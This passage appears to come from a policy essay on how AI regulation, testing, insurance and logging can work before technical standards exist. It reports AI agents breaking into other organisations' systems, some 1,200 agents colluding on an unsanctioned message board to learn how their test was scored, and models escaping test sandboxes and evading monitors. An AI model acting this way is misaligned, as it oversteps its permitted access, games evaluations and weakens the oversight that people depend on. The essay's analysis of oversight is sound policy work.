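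FHIR's early users settled such questions through the Argonaut project, and the code has a similar forum, a taskforce of signatories chaired by the AI Office. Argonaut's members could test an interpretation by checking whether two programs exchanged data, but it is harder to test whether a company has the "healthy risk culture" that the same commitment calls for.

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they began. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the earlier supervision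 as very cooperative. The AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the code or found another way to meet its three chapters.

The AI Office has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers, members of the public and companies that build on other companies' models, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The whistleblower channel may be the most useful, because in the eClinicalWorks case a technician found problems that the certification laboratory had missed.

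So far there is better evidence that the code and the Act help the EU get information than that they prevent harm. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code, but in the summer of 2026 agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's model attacked three of them. Stanciuc reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the Commission could treat the break-ins as failures of risk assessment during internal research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far.

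Another weakness is that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves. In November three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. Their letter, which Uuk summarises, also calls on the Commission to go beyond information requests if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market.

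### Common specifications

If a standard does not arrive, the European Commission can write the technical requirements itself. The Commission's *Article 41* calls these "common specifications" and sets two conditions. The Commission must have requested a standard and been refused, received nothing by the deadline, or received something inadequate. There must also be no reference to a suitable standard in the Official Journal, and none expected within a reasonable period.

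A company that follows a common specification gets the presumption of conformity, while any other company must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The specification therefore puts more pressure on companies than a voluntary standard. The Commission must repeal it once the Official Journal lists a harmonised standard on the same subject.

The first condition rules out common specifications for general-purpose models today, because the Commission has never requested standards for them. If it requested standards in January 2027 and again allowed 23 months, it could not act on a missed deadline before December 2028.

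The deadline for high-risk systems passed in August 2025, so the second condition matters more. The logging standard will probably arrive in 2027, which is arguably within a reasonable period. The Commission has a stronger case on accuracy, where the only main European draft covers computer vision. But the Commission would have to devise the measurements that the standards committee has not managed to agree on.

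The EU has used the same kind of power in medicine. In 2022 it issued common specifications for high-risk laboratory tests, including HIV tests. The specifications set minimum performance and the number of samples a manufacturer must examine. Laboratories already knew how to measure whether an HIV test works, but for many AI requirements there is no method for measuring whether a system meets them.

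In October 2025 the Commission was not considering common specifications for AI. *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that officials told lawmakers they had too little time and too few resources. The postponement of the high-risk duties has since weakened the argument about time. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* describes a plan to issue non-binding guidelines instead of common specifications. Guidelines are quicker to write, but a company that follows them still has to prove that it complies.

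A broader reform could help later. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to clarify when it may use common specifications and to let companies use interim outputs of the standards process to help show conformity. A company might then be able to rely on an advanced draft, much as developers relied on FHIR's trial versions. The Commission expects its proposals to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the Council still have to agree, so the reform is unlikely to help much with the duties that begin in December 2027.

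### Published safety frameworks

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of frontier models to write and publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act adds a similar duty in January 2027. Under SB 53, the framework must describe how the company uses national and international standards. A company can comply now by describing its approach to the few standards that exist, and it will have to cover more as others appear.

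This approach is weak because each company chooses its own promises. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that helps novices with a dangerous task in more than 5% of trials, while another promises to "consider further safeguards" if its tests raise concerns. If both release models that help novices in 8% of trials, only the first has clearly broken its promise. The law could therefore punish the more precise company and encourage others to make vague promises.

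*The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) makes the more general criticism that providers increasingly set the standards by which others measure their AI systems. Safety frameworks are a clear example. Journalists, employees and courts can compare a company's conduct with its framework, but the law is too new to tell whether frameworks change decisions. California's fines are also small for the largest companies, at up to $1 million per violation, whereas the EU's 3% of sales would be €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion.

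### Testing by government institutes

Standards matter most when different people run the tests. A single institute that tests every company's models in the same way can compare them and track changes over time without waiting for a standard. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes and found that recent models more often evaded a monitor with access only to their actions. The VA set a small precedent in health care by testing new types of scanner with its own system instead of relying on manufacturers' claims.

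The disadvantage is that a mistake by the institute affects every result. If its prompts happen to suit one company's model, the ranking will be wrong in the same way each time, and there will be no second laboratory to notice. The institute can reduce this risk by publishing its method, though it may have to keep the prompts secret.

Access and staff are the practical limits. The British institute depends on companies' cooperation, whereas the AI Office can demand documents and access to models. But the unit responsible has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If a thorough inspection took four people three months, the whole unit could complete 36 a year by doing nothing else. That would be enough to examine the main developers' new models, but the unit also has to read documents, answer complaints and investigate incidents.

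### Evaluators inside companies

Evaluators who work inside an AI company can see how it trained a model and how it uses the model internally, which an institute that receives the finished model cannot. In October 2026 Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators*, and compared it to resident bank examiners, who work in the banks they supervise. OpenAI followed in November with agreements described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

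| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Such evaluators need very little from a standard, because they can ask the engineer who designed an unfamiliar log field what it means. They can also find things nobody thought to put on a form. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. METR did this before either company announced its new arrangement, so the case shows the value of outside access, not of a permanent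 presence.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence, because examiners have a legal right of access while METR needs Anthropic's consent. An evaluator who hopes to keep that access may hesitate to publish a damaging finding. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, so METR's terms are not typical even within one company.

Because METR works in both companies, its staff may recognise at one a problem they have seen at the other, if confidentiality rules let them use what they know. But if METR tends to overlook a certain kind of failure, it could miss it at both. Governments could improve on these arrangements by giving evaluators a legal right of access and letting regulators read the unredacted reports. A regulator deciding whether to act can learn little from a sentence such as "the model evaded the monitor in [redacted]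 of 400 attempts".

### Insurance, procurement and liability

Insurers and customers can influence companies that government inspectors will never visit. An insurer can refuse to cover an AI agent's mistakes until the business has tested the agent.

Insurers seldom do this now. Trout and colleagues find that most of the risk from AI agents falls under "silent coverage", meaning ordinary policies that cover AI losses without mentioning them or charging for them. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one business in five reported having mature rules for autonomous agents. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses, which leaves businesses without cover and gives insurers no reason to check those businesses' safeguards.

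Insurance also works badly when many customers suffer the same loss at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. But three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments. If they have equal shares, about 270 of the insurer's customers depend on each one. A single fault that hurt all 270 would cost $270 million, or 27 years of expected claims. For the worst cases, Trout and colleagues want special institutions, including a mutual insurer for frontier developers and government support.

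They think insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if they share data and help develop standards. The lead author works for a company in this market, which is a reason for some caution about that date. In medicine, the Closed Claims Project pooled data from malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices, which helped reduce deaths sharply and made insurance easier to get. AI insurers could pool their claims in the same way if they recorded similar facts about each loss.

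A large customer can get results faster than an insurer because it decides what to buy. The VA did this with DICOM. A government buying AI agents could likewise require a record of each tool call, with its arguments and any human approval, before an official logging standard is in use. A small clinic lacks the bargaining power to do this. If every ministry writes its own list, suppliers will face incompatible demands, so governments should agree on one list.

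Courts can hold a company liable without an existing standard, because they can decide afterwards whether it was careless. The eClinicalWorks settlement shows how much a legal claim can cost a supplier. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The case may clarify what counts as reasonable care, but probably not soon.

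Courts also depend on the records a company happened to keep. If a customer's folder is deleted and the log contains only the conversation, the customer may be unable to prove that the agent deleted it. Standards would help here too, since a court could ask whether the company had followed accepted practice.

### Should duties wait for standards?

Some governments wanted to freeze parts of the AI Act until the standards were ready. CADE reports that they argued companies cannot comply without clear technical benchmarks. Suppose 2,000 software companies each spend €100,000 on logging systems, and the final standard forces half of them to start again. That would waste €100 million and make nobody safer. Authorities in different countries might also set different requirements in the meantime.

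Small companies would suffer most. CEPA points out that large companies can afford to follow both the ISO standard for managing AI and the new European one, while small suppliers may struggle to pay the consultants and auditors. Vague duties also put small companies at a disadvantage, because large ones can pay lawyers to interpret them. HHS had good reason not to finalise the attachment standard it proposed in 2005, because hospitals would have had to build systems around technically immature specifications.

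Opponents of waiting reply that it lets the companies decide when their duties begin. The companies supply many of the experts who write the standards, and if a duty begins only when the standard is finished, anyone who dislikes the duty has a reason to prolong the drafting. The wait could be very long even if everyone acts in good faith. The central forecast for routine use of evaluation standards is 2041, and several generations of models will be released and replaced before then.

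Instead, they would require results and check them directly. A law can require a company to keep its agents out of other people's computers without specifying how, and an inspector can ask for evidence that the company has done so. The two summer break-ins strengthen this argument, because the people affected needed protection sooner than a standards committee could have defined a sandbox.

Supporters of waiting reasonably answer that a duty without a standard may be hard to enforce. For example, it is still unclear whether OpenAI should have reported more of its incidents. Direct inspection needs staff that most regulators don't have. When a law leaves the details open, companies fill them in themselves, as with California's frameworks, so acting early does not necessarily stop companies from setting the pace.

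HIPAA allows a rough comparison between imposing a duty before a standard exists and waiting for the standard, since the same law led to both. Its audit-log duty began without a required format, and within about seven years nearly all the hospitals surveyed kept logs. Its duty on claims attachments waited for a standard, and hospitals still often send them by fax or post. On this evidence, starting with an imperfect duty is better than waiting for a standard.

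A hospital can start an audit log on its own, but it cannot send an electronic attachment unless the insurer can read it. That difference is a better guide to when AI duties should start than a general rule for or against waiting. An AI company can store its agents' actions, report a break-in in plain language or let an inspector in without first agreeing on anything with its competitors, so those duties should apply now. Duties that depend on comparable results, such as a maximum score on a dangerous-capability test, should wait until there is a sound common method.

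Regulators can also enforce the detailed requirements gradually. An AI regulator could be as lenient about the contents of logs as CMS was about billing formats in 2003. It could penalise companies from the first day for keeping no logs, but wait until the standard has been out for a year before penalising them for using the wrong fields. The regulator should set the end of the lenient period in advance. Medicare set no end date in 2003, so hospitals had little reason to hurry.

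### From a few developers to thousands of companies

Most of these arrangements work because there are so few frontier developers. The table shows roughly what each arrangement requires for every additional company it covers.

| Arrangement | Needed for each additional company | Practical for thousands? |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Regulators who read its documents and question it | No |
| Published frameworks | Someone who reads the framework and checks it against events | Only in part |
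| Government testing | About one person-year for a thorough inspection | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Several skilled people who stay | No |
| Insurance | A questionnaire and perhaps an automated test | Yes, if insurers offer cover |
| Procurement | A standard contract clause | Yes, for suppliers to large buyers |
| Liability | Nothing until someone is harmed | Yes, but slowly |

If 5,000 companies sold high-risk systems, inspecting each once a year would take 5,000 inspectors at the rate assumed above. Much of that work would fall to national authorities, which, as EUbusiness reports, enforce the transparency rules and bans for systems outside the AI Office's remit. Their effectiveness depends on member states appointing and funding them. Harmonised standards are much harder to replace for these companies than for the frontier developers, because a regulator with little time can check a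 hiring tool against a common list far more easily than it can judge 5,000 separate explanations.

Still, most of these companies rely on a few model providers, and regulators can use that. If the main providers' platforms stored tool calls, model versions and approvals by default, thousands of customers would have usable logs without designing their own logging. FHIR reached most American hospitals in a similar way, through a few suppliers' software updates. Customers would still have to record what happens outside the platform, such as a recruiter's reasons for overruling a ranking.

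FDA offers a web form to companies without E2B software, and regulators could do the same for AI incident reports. A small AI company with one incident a year could type its report into the form, and the regulator could store the answers in whatever format is current. If the format changed, the regulator would update the form, so the company wouldn't have to buy anything.

### Which records can be converted later

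Interim records will be more useful if regulators can convert them once a standard exists. The E2B experience suggests recording each fact separately, because no program can determine which of two events a shared "serious" label refers to. It also helps to keep the raw material behind each judgement, since a later standard may require a different judgement.

| Interim record | Easy to convert | Hard or impossible to convert |
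|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Dates, model version and permissions in separate fields | Details that nobody wrote down, or one severity label for several events |
| Agent log | Tool calls with times, arguments and results | A conversation without the actions behind it |
| Evaluation | Prompts, settings and the result of every attempt | A single percentage |
| Safety framework | Numerical thresholds and named responsibilities | General promises |
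| Embedded evaluator's report | Findings with the underlying data | Conclusions whose evidence the company has redacted |
| Insurance claim | Date, loss and technical cause | A confidential settlement with no stated cause |

A summary of an evaluation can leave out results that a future standard requires. In the earlier example, a model tried 100 programming tasks five times each, and its expected score was 60, 69 or 51 depending on how testers counted the attempts. A company that keeps all 500 results can calculate whichever of these scores a future standard prescribes. If it keeps only the 69% score, it would have to run the test again, and by then it may have retired the model. If the company also saves the model's answers, it can regrade them should the standard change the grading.

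Storing everything is risky because prompts and logs can contain personal data or instructions for dangerous tasks. A company could restrict access to the sensitive text and put the rest in a simple header that any regulator can read. The American rule for claims attachments works much like this, adding a machine-readable header to what may be only a scanned page. An AI company could add a case number, a model version and the relevant dates to its free-text reports today, and code the rest once a standard exists.
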